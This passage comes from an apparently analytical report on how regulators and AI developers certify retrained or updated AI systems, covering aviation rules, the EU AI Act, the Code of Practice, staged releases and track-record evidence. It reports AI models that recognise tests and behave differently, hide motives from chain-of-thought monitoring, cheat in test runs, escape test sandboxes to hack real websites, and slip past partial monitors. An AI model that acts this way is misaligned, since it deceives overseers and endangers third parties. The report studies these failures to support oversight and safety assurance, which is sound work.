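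A learning system may change between one flight and the next, so nobody can check each version. The FAA would have to approve the learning process itself, and suggests that this might take constant monitoring or repeated certification. The agency treats this as a low-priority research topic.

Under this definition, most language models are learned systems because their weights stay fixed between releases, but a system that also builds up a memory during use is harder to classify. A regulator would have to decide whether the FAA's distinction applies to the model or to the whole product.

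The FAA has a technical reason for wanting fresh evidence. Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and each requirement to something the aircraft must do. These links show what to recheck after a change, but no requirement corresponds to any particular weight in a neural network. The FAA therefore expects to rely more on stress tests of the AI component, followed by tests of the system around it and of the whole aircraft. Most of this evidence applies only to the version tested. Evidence for the hardware the AI runs on is more likely to carry over to a new version, since engineers can still develop the hardware by conventional methods.

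Aviation engineers sort failures into five classes, from no effect on safety to catastrophic, and the class determines how much proof a system needs. The FAA suggests allowing AI first in functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and gaining experience with it in small drones and experimental aircraft before allowing it in airliners.

This resembles NASA's practice of putting cheap payloads on new rockets. Launching small satellites builds up a record for that particular rocket, whereas the FAA mainly wants to learn which methods of testing AI work, so that it can apply them to other products.

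Europe's regulator, EASA, sorts AI by its relationship with the people using it. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities:

- **Level 0** systems collect and analyse information without any direct link to a decision.
- **Level 1** systems help a person to understand a situation or decide what to do.
- **Level 2** systems make decisions or act automatically while a person oversees them.
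- **Level 3** systems operate with little or no human intervention.

A Level 1 adviser could contribute to a crash if a tired crew always followed its advice, so the level alone does not determine the danger. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks everything it produces, so tools whose work people actually check could be much easier to retrain.

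As of late 2026, neither agency seems to have a settled general rule for approving a retrained model. EASA published its first regulatory proposal in November 2025. A second, applying the framework to each branch of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists the first proposal and a June draft of new technical guidance, but not the second proposal.

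For now, the FAA deals with AI project by project. It planned to publish its first position papers on specific uses in early 2026, but set no date for general guidance or for the industry standard it hopes to use. It thought methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be ready within three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both agencies as still working on guidance and lists retraining among the unsolved problems.

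### The AI Act: did the provider plan the change?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or works as part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

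Under the Act, a change is substantial only if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (text reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*). It must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified at the outset and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

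The EU thus allows planning ahead much as the FDA does, but with a weaker check on the plan. The FDA reviews each change control plan itself. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, which determines how many later changes will need a new one. A provider could be tempted to cover almost every possible change in the first assessment. The requirements still apply after a planned change, but nobody has to reassess the changed system before it is released.

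CERRE tests the definition on a hiring tool approved for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video interviews, the change is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some groups of people. It might lower the score needed to reach the shortlist, changing who gets an interview without changing the model. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one. CERRE leaves these cases open. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, and all three have an interest in how strictly the EU treats updates.)

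An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. For aircraft, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

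A high-risk system on the market before its delayed deadline can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, unless its design later changes significantly. Cooley notes that such a change brings the full obligations with it. A strict rule about changes can therefore keep a worse version in use. A company with an old hiring tool, for example, has a reason to avoid improving it after December 2027, even if an update would make it fairer.

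### The Code of Practice: relying on an earlier model

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose to compare a change with. For the most capable ones, the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do this and lists four such risks that every provider must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

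A provider can lighten its work by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. It must show this separately for each risk. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, the provider found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
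2. The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a provider's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The newer model then has to meet three more:

1. The provider can foresee no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor rise in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
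3. No known difference between the models, for instance in their capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* words the last two conditions slightly differently. It requires the benchmarks to measure both general capabilities and those specific to the risk, and does not mention differences in architecture. Both versions require the provider to allow a wide safety margin for missing information and measurement error. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

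A model that qualifies for a given risk does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, its provider can also skip the six-monthly report updates the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists an exemption from publishing summaries. The provider must still explain to the AI Office how the model meets each condition.

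Almost no model would meet the second condition without its margin of error. If two equally capable models take ten benchmarks and luck decides which scores higher on each, the newer one has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of never scoring higher. But the conditions do not specify how large a "negligible" margin may be, so the provider has to judge.

Capability benchmarks also miss changes in behaviour. The models that became misaligned after training on insecure code scored as well as before on general knowledge, so they could have met the second condition. The third condition covers tendencies as well as capabilities, but only differences that the provider knows about or has reason to expect. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it released the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, and a provider in that position could honestly report no known difference.

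The Code guards better against gradual drift because a newer reference model must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped part of it apparently cannot serve as the reference for the next model, so small increases in risk should not build up unnoticed from version to version. However, models from before July 2025 qualify as references without a full assessment if they are on the market and give no reasonable grounds for concern. This is close to relying on flight heritage, although the Code requires no minimum amount of safe use.

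A provider that changes a model already on sale must update its report if the change materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable. Examples in the Future of Life Institute copy include further training, new tools and more computation per answer, where these materially change what the model can do or tends to do. The provider must finish a full assessment before releasing a deliberate change of this kind.

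Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is an adequate way to comply with the law, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The legal duties behind the Code have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### The same retrained model under each set of rules

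Suppose an image-recognition model does not change while in service and is right 90% of the time on every kind of image. Its developer then retrains it on new data. The new version is right 92% of the time on common images, which make up nine-tenths of the total, but only 80% of the time on rare images. Its average accuracy rises to 90.8%, but its error rate on rare images doubles from 10% to 20%.

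| Rules | Can the old evidence stand? | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a plan that covers the retraining | Yes | Pass every test in the plan |
| FDA, without such a plan | Only if the change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Otherwise, make a new submission |
| FAA | Not for the model itself, though evidence about the rest of the aircraft may still apply | Show that the new version is safe, with effort in proportion to the risk |
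| AI Act, for a high-risk system (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, if the first assessment planned for the retraining, or if the change affects neither compliance nor purpose | Otherwise, complete a new conformity assessment |
| Code of Practice, if this were a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes, if the reasons for accepting each risk still hold | Otherwise, complete a full assessment before release |

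The FDA's approach gives the clearest answer if the plan has the right tests. If the plan requires a minimum score on each kind of image, the new version fails and the maker cannot release it under the plan. If it sets a minimum only for the average score, the new version passes and more patients with unusual scans get a wrong result. The FDA's guidance calls for a device to remain safe and effective for all the groups of patients it serves, so FDA reviewers should object to the second plan.

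The FAA's approach is the most cautious about the model and the most expensive for the developer. For a camera that helps a pilot find the runway, the rare images might show landings in fog, when the pilot needs the help most. Testers would probably find the problem if they covered the full range of operating conditions, as the FAA expects.

Under the AI Act, whether the change reopens the approval could depend on the provider's own first assessment. A plan in that assessment for "periodic retraining on recent data" might cover the new version, although the provider would still be responsible if that version's accuracy on rare images no longer met the requirements.

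Under the Code, the better average would be a possible warning, because a more capable model could also be more useful for an attack, but a rise of 0.8 points might count as minor. The extra mistakes on rare images would probably not matter under the Code unless they contributed to a systemic risk, so a hospital using the model would need some other protection against them.

The harm in this example is much easier to detect than the benefit. Testers would need about 21,000 images per version to have an 80% chance of confirming the higher average at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 200 rare images per version to detect the doubled error rate. Testing both versions on the same images would usually reduce these numbers. It is therefore practical for a developer to check the rare cases after every retraining, as long as someone has already identified which ones matter.

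## Frontier AI models in 2025 and 2026: staged release and track record as evidence

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider may rely partly on its assessment of an earlier model. Similarly, Anthropic's risk reports count the good conduct of earlier models in everyday use as evidence about the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI also release their strongest models in stages, beginning with a small number of users. This resembles the staged approval of Crew Dragon, but the record from one stage seldom seems to decide whether the next begins.

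### Who gets a new model first

Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model first to its own staff and then to a small group of outside customers, according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The model was not open to the public when Anthropic published the update that April. Limiting access reduced the danger from outside use so much that Anthropic left that danger out of its assessment.

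Internal use came first, but it was not the safest stage. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and research, often without watching each step, and the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about, such as tampering with safety research. NASA puts cheap payloads on a new rocket before it puts people on it, whereas a new AI model starts work inside the company that is building its successors, where misconduct could do unusual damage. But the staff there know best what to look for.

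In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) released its next large model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of the model's capabilities. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version. That month the US government began to influence who could use new models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and that Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

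OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, OpenAI had not planned this restriction but agreed to it at the White House's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

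### What opens the next stage

Whoever controls access can widen it after good test results, after a fixed time, or after a satisfactory operating record. OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 depended mainly on tests. In August it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

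OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of those results, so the tests were a real barrier. But they can serve as one only while they still distinguish between models. Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios reported that the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every new model gets top marks, a developer needs other evidence, and an operating record is an obvious candidate.

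The US government's early access is closer to a waiting period. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order creates no mandatory licence, according to Just Security. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Officials can run their own tests during that period, but outsiders cannot tell which results, if any, would delay a release. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

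Stages that depend on an operating record are the hardest to find. The nearest example is from the evaluation of Claude Opus 4 before its public release in May 2025. In the first week of internal use, Anthropic staff generated about 15,000 logs with the company's programming tool. An older model read more than 95% of them, and a researcher then examined the 50 or so that looked most suspicious (Anthropic, 2025). This record had a defined unit (the log) and a nearly complete review, which most counts of AI use lack.

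Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a rule on how many tasks a model must complete in limited release, or how few anomalies it must have, before general release. A limited release contains the damage while it lasts and teaches the company something, but it is much looser than the rules for twin-engine airliners, whose makers and airlines know in advance what engine shutdown rate will qualify them for longer routes.

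### From earlier models to the next one

Anthropic makes more formal use of operating records in its risk reports, where it estimates the danger that a model will take harmful actions on its own. In the first of these, Anthropic (2025) considered whether Opus 4 might have dangerous goals that it hid during testing. Part of the answer rested on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7:

1. Customers had used Sonnet 3.7 extremely widely, and Anthropic's staff had used it on the company's research systems.
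2. Its behaviour had not changed in any major way that mattered for safety between testing, internal use and public use.
3. If Anthropic's training tended to produce models that hide bad behaviour during tests, at least some of that behaviour should have appeared after release.
4. Opus 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7 in design and scale, so it probably did not hide such behaviour either.

Anthropic left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's own public use because it wanted an argument that it could apply to later models before their release. The fourth step is the weak point because, like the calculations for driverless cars, it assumes that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the old version's record provides no evidence for that.

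Anthropic dealt with this by listing changes and discoveries that would put the assessment in doubt until it had investigated further. They come closer to NASA's frozen configuration than anything else in these reports. Some of the main ones are:

| What changes | When the old assessment comes into doubt |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Almost any new fine-tuned model in broad use, except for small patches that use less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning computation and should not affect its alignment |
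| Scale | At least five times as much reinforcement learning, or gains from initial training equivalent to five times the computation |
| Reasoning | An improvement worth at least three months of progress at the pace of early 2025 |
| Oversight | Use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does |
| Conduct | A model that has been through an alignment audit unexpectedly attempts a seriously harmful action |

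Opus 4.1, a modest update, stayed within these limits after a shorter audit. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside them, since Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models recognised tests more often. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report in October 2025, so the assessment was already out of date for its newest models when it appeared.

A company that builds a product on another developer's model has even less control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the developer may update the model without involving the company, so the company cannot assume that the configuration it assessed will stay the same.

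The argument from similarity became weaker as models improved faster. Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, than earlier models had been of theirs, so Anthropic gave the older models' record less weight. It still considered the record some evidence, because the parts of training that matter most for alignment had changed less. Anthropic used the argument again in its August 2026 report on Mythos 5 and Model 2. It saw no severe and widespread misalignment in earlier models and inferred that there was none. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of that report, shows that this inference works only if the models could not have misbehaved without Anthropic noticing.

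### METR's objections

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of these reports with access to unpublished material. It agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Opus 4 was very low. However, it thought that a model might learn during training to recognise tests, or to avoid disclosing its motives, without ever writing this in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Reading that text would then not show what the model had learned.

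METR also asked Anthropic to document incidents more carefully and share them with reviewers, so that a report of no concerning incidents would be more convincing. The review itself gave a reason for this, because Anthropic had to correct something it told METR about training. Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide its motives there. Anthropic first said that it had done a negligible amount of this, but when METR asked for details, it looked again and found that the amount might not have been negligible.

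Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 to make dangerous goals very unlikely. METR disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), saying that the differences in scale and training were plausibly large enough to prevent it from drawing strong assurance from Opus 4.5's behaviour. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the two sets of tests were not fully comparable.

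METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low, and it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It gave more weight to the new model's own record than to its predecessor's, which is sensible because that record is for the configuration under review. But METR had this evidence only because Anthropic released the model before METR finished its review. Also, a few weeks of use can reveal only dangers that tend to appear that quickly.

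Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of this review, though METR reports that it had to reword only one minor point. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

### How a clean record can mislead

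Anthropic concedes that a model with bad goals might behave well for months after its release, or misbehave only in ways nobody noticed, to avoid getting caught. Its clean record would then not show that it was safe. Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because models with the same tendency but less skill at hiding it should have been caught first. That argument is good when models improve gradually, but weaker after a jump in ability.

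A clean track record is stronger evidence of safety when dangerous goals would be likely to show early. Suppose reviewers initially see a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals. If such goals had a 90% chance of becoming apparent within the first few months, a clean record over that period would lower the reviewers' estimate to about 1%. If that chance were only 20%, the same record would lower their estimate to about 8%.

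Even a model with little skill at deception can have failures that go unrecorded, because monitoring is incomplete. In mid-2025, an automated monitor checked 10% of the code changes and commands that the programming tool produced for most of Anthropic's staff. In a trial, the monitor caught half of the simulated attacks, which were designed to be subtle. A single subtle attack would therefore have had roughly a 5% chance of detection. The chance was somewhat higher in practice because the monitor also reviewed earlier steps in the same task. Repeated attacks would have been much easier to catch. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring to nearly all such use.

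Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, AI agents had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misconduct.

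A track record can also come from a different configuration than the one being certified, without anyone realising. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those conversations could have been mistakenly counted as safe use of the filtered model.

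### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a rocket on a certification flight, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can pick up signs that a situation is artificial. Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

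The figures for earlier models were far lower in 2025, though they come from different methods and so do not form a single trend. Anthropic found clear written signs that the model knew it was being tested in about 5% of the conversations in its automated audit of Opus 4. Written signs can also understate how often a model recognizes a test. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

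Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being evaluated, and less when researchers added it. Good behaviour when a model suspects a test is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

The 96% figure needs some care, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it. A model that was equally suspicious in real work might behave equally well there, so the danger comes from a difference in suspicion between the two settings. For example, a model might misbehave on 1% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave on 4 tasks in 10,000 during evaluation and 90 in 10,000 in real use. More evaluations of the same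 kind would only measure the lower rate more precisely.

Developers can narrow the gap mainly by watching models do real work, where there is no artificial scenario to detect, and by making their tests more realistic. In 2025 Anthropic found that the problems it saw in real use, such as code written merely to pass a program's checks, had generally shown up in testing too. It also saw little change in Opus 4's behaviour when the model identified a scenario as a test. Both findings are reassuring about Opus 4, but they are weaker evidence about a model that identifies nearly every evaluation as a possible test.

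Anthropic has also tried filtering out test scenarios that look artificial, and it generates new scenarios for each round of tests so that models cannot learn to recognise a fixed set. METR doubts that new scenarios help much, because it expects models to recognise them as artificial too. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then alter the model's internal activity during a test, as was possible with Mythos Preview, and would rely less on what the model writes about whether it suspects a test.

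Real use and realistic tests reveal different dangers. A few weeks of ordinary office work can show how often a model cheats or exceeds its instructions, but it will seldom give the model a chance to cause a catastrophe. Testers have to construct that chance, and a model is more likely to identify a rare, dramatic opportunity as a test. NASA had a similar problem with Crew Dragon's escape engines, which no normal flight would have used, but being tested does not change how an engine behaves.

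### Trials that endanger other people

A mistaken belief that a situation is a test can also cause harm. Anthropic reports that in some of its cybersecurity exercises, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation when it was on the real internet. The environment contained clear evidence that the situation was real, and the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. When researchers edited the record to make this clearer, the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic stresses that its models never did anything except try to solve the exercises.

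OpenAI had similar trouble. Both companies have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account (December 2026) of a Bloomberg report. Forkast (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

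Testers sometimes contribute to the problem. AISI describes one exercise that a set-up error made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. The incident did no damage, but it shows that a trial meant to produce evidence of safety can endanger people who never agreed to take part.

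Anthropic treated such events as evidence even though no catastrophe followed, which NASA failed to do with the damaged seals on the Shuttle's boosters. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity tests.

Before an uncrewed commercial launch in the United States, a rocket company needs a separate licence from the FAA, which covers the danger to the public. The FAA's rules limit the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public to 0.0001 per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one person must not exceed one in a million. The company must also show that it can pay for the damage a failure might cause, usually through insurance.

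An unproven rocket can meet these limits if it flies over empty sea and the company can end the flight when it strays. The company can then find out whether the rocket works without risking other people's lives. A similar licence for AI trials would require a developer to show, before the first task, that an agent cannot reach outside systems, and that someone would notice if it did and could stop it quickly. An agent could meet those conditions long before anyone knew whether it was fit for high-stakes work.

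The limits would be harder to set for AI. Engineers can calculate where the pieces of a rocket might fall, but an agent that gets onto the internet could reach a computer almost anywhere. People also notice an exploding rocket at once, whereas Anthropic discovered its agents' internet access only in a later review. A developer would therefore have to test the barriers by trying to break through them and checking that the alarms go off.

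The United States does not seem to have such a licence for AI trials, and the order of June 2026 did not create one. After the containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said that voluntary reports from companies were insufficient, according to LawAI. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases, and more information about how companies use models internally. Without mandatory reporting, developers decide which incidents to include in their own safety records, even though they hope to gain from clean ones.

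## A staged certificate for an AI agent, worked through with numbers

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have no published rule for giving an AI wider permission based on its operating record. Researchers have proposed several such rules, and the state of Utah is trying one on AI that renews prescriptions. The rules differ mainly in what they count and who decides. None seems to require that the AI stay unchanged for a fixed period, though a freeze of this kind was central to what NASA asked of Falcon 9.

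### Proposals to certify AI by its failure rate

In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a similar limit for AI. A public authority would first set the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer must then show, by sampling, that the system's failure rate is below the limit. Levy and Perl compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility, and argue that engineers cannot make that choice for everyone else.

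The second step is weaker. The sampling tool makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records how confident the network is in its best wrong answer to each. If these scores follow a bell curve, its tail gives the chance of an error, even if no error occurred in the sample. With language models the scores often don't follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl concede that the formal guarantee then fails. In one such test the estimate was off by only 0.17 percentage points, but that is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit in their main example, an automatic braking system. To support that limit at 99% confidence, their formula for the margin of error would also need about 2.3 billion billion images, while a plain count of flawless trials would need about 4.6 billion.

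Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or change of domain, but they set no minimum period between updates.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes widening an agent's permission one skill at a time. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that have no outside effect, then submits work for approval, and finally acts alone. To move up from the drafting stage, its correction rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier, and a person must agree. The software automatically moves it back down if corrections increase. Weber and Taneja, who work for the AI company Pheo, warn that a low correction rate may only mean reviewers have stopped paying attention, so they recommend periodic planted checks.

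Under their rule, a flawless agent could never move up, because needing no corrections in either batch doesn't count as improvement. The design also feeds corrections back to the agent within hours instead of freezing the agent.

Other schemes don't give numbers. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, want an outside body to test each agent privately and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it will operate. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages and makes progress through them depend on "demonstrated reliability", but doesn't define how much is enough.

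### Utah's prescription pilot

In October 2025 Utah signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The law does not normally let AI handle prescriptions. Utah waived its rules, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. The state requires "consistent safety" before each new phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The letter answered a request by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials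 refused because doctors were still approving every renewal.

Public accounts differ on how many renewals doctors review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10%. If all 1,250 reviews in the Stanford account found no harmful renewal, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 417 at 95% confidence. At that rate, the next 20,000 renewals could include about 48 harmful ones. Doctronic's founders said that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

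Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because nobody sought a second opinion on renewals that the first doctor had approved.

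The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined, and a Doctronic founder said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That change would make the AI more likely to approve a renewal it should refuse, and the first-phase results would come from the older, more cautious version. The main terms of Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) require monthly figures on how often doctors agree with the AI and reports of any harm, but they do not require the model to stay the same.

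### Three stages for an agent on a power grid

A stricter scheme would fix the numbers and the reset rule in advance. Suppose an electricity company wants an AI agent to adjust voltage settings at 500 substations. The agent makes about 20 decisions a day at each substation, for a total of about 10,000 a day. A serious failure is a decision that would cut off customers, damage equipment or push the voltage outside legal limits if nothing stopped it. The regulator will let the agent act alone only if it makes no more than one such decision per million.

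| | Advising | Acting with approval | Acting alone within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | One recommendation about a live situation | One proposed change and, if an operator approves it, its execution | One decision, including a decision to change nothing |
| Serious failure | Advice that would have caused serious harm | A harmful proposal, even if the operator rejects it, or a harmful error in carrying out an approved one | A harmful action, even if a safety device blocks it, or any attempt to get round the limits |
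| Record needed | 30,000 tasks without a serious failure | 3 million tasks without a serious failure | Continued monitoring, with a return to approval after any serious failure |
| Reset rule | Any change restarts the count | Any change restarts the count, unless the evaluator grants credit for the old record | A new version goes back to acting with approval |
| Judge | The company's engineers, with spot checks by an outside evaluator | The outside evaluator | The regulator |

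A harmful proposal counts as a failure even when someone catches it, just as an engine shutdown counts under the ETOPS rules. Engineers can test each proposal by running it through a simulation of the grid. Because operators still make every decision, the first stage needs only enough tasks to rule out a serious failure rate above one in 10,000. At full volume that takes three days, which is too short to include both a heatwave and a winter storm, so the regulator should also list the situations the record must cover.

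The count starts again at the second stage because acting brings new ways to fail. A record of good advice is no evidence that the agent can undo a change when a switch sticks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, associates advice mainly with wasted time and misleading explanations, and action with unsafe changes and slow rollbacks. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it seems right for a power grid too.

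The judges need some independence from the company that profits if the agent passes. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, has separated these roles in its programme to build AI agents for heart-failure patients. Three companies are building the agents, Stanford University is building a separate AI to supervise them, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University will evaluate the results.

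### How long three million tasks take

Ruling out a rate above one serious failure per million tasks, at 95% confidence, takes about 3 million tasks without a serious failure, by the same formula as for rocket flights and driverless miles. It takes more tasks if a failure occurs or if reviewers miss some failures.

| What reviewers saw | If they notice every failure | If they notice half |
|---|---|---|
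| No serious failure | 3.0 million tasks, 300 days | 6.0 million tasks, 600 days |
| One serious failure | 4.7 million tasks, 474 days | 9.5 million tasks, 949 days |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the count begins. If a company can aim for 3 million flawless tasks and switch to the longer trial after a failure, an agent exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

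To estimate how many failures reviewers miss, the evaluator can plant harmful proposals that the system will not carry out even if reviewers approve them. If reviewers catch 100 of 200, the real detection rate could be as low as 44%, so a cautious evaluator would ask for 6.8 million tasks. Reviewing 10,000 proposals a day at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, which requires more than ten people on eight-hour shifts, and reviewers miss more when they are tired.

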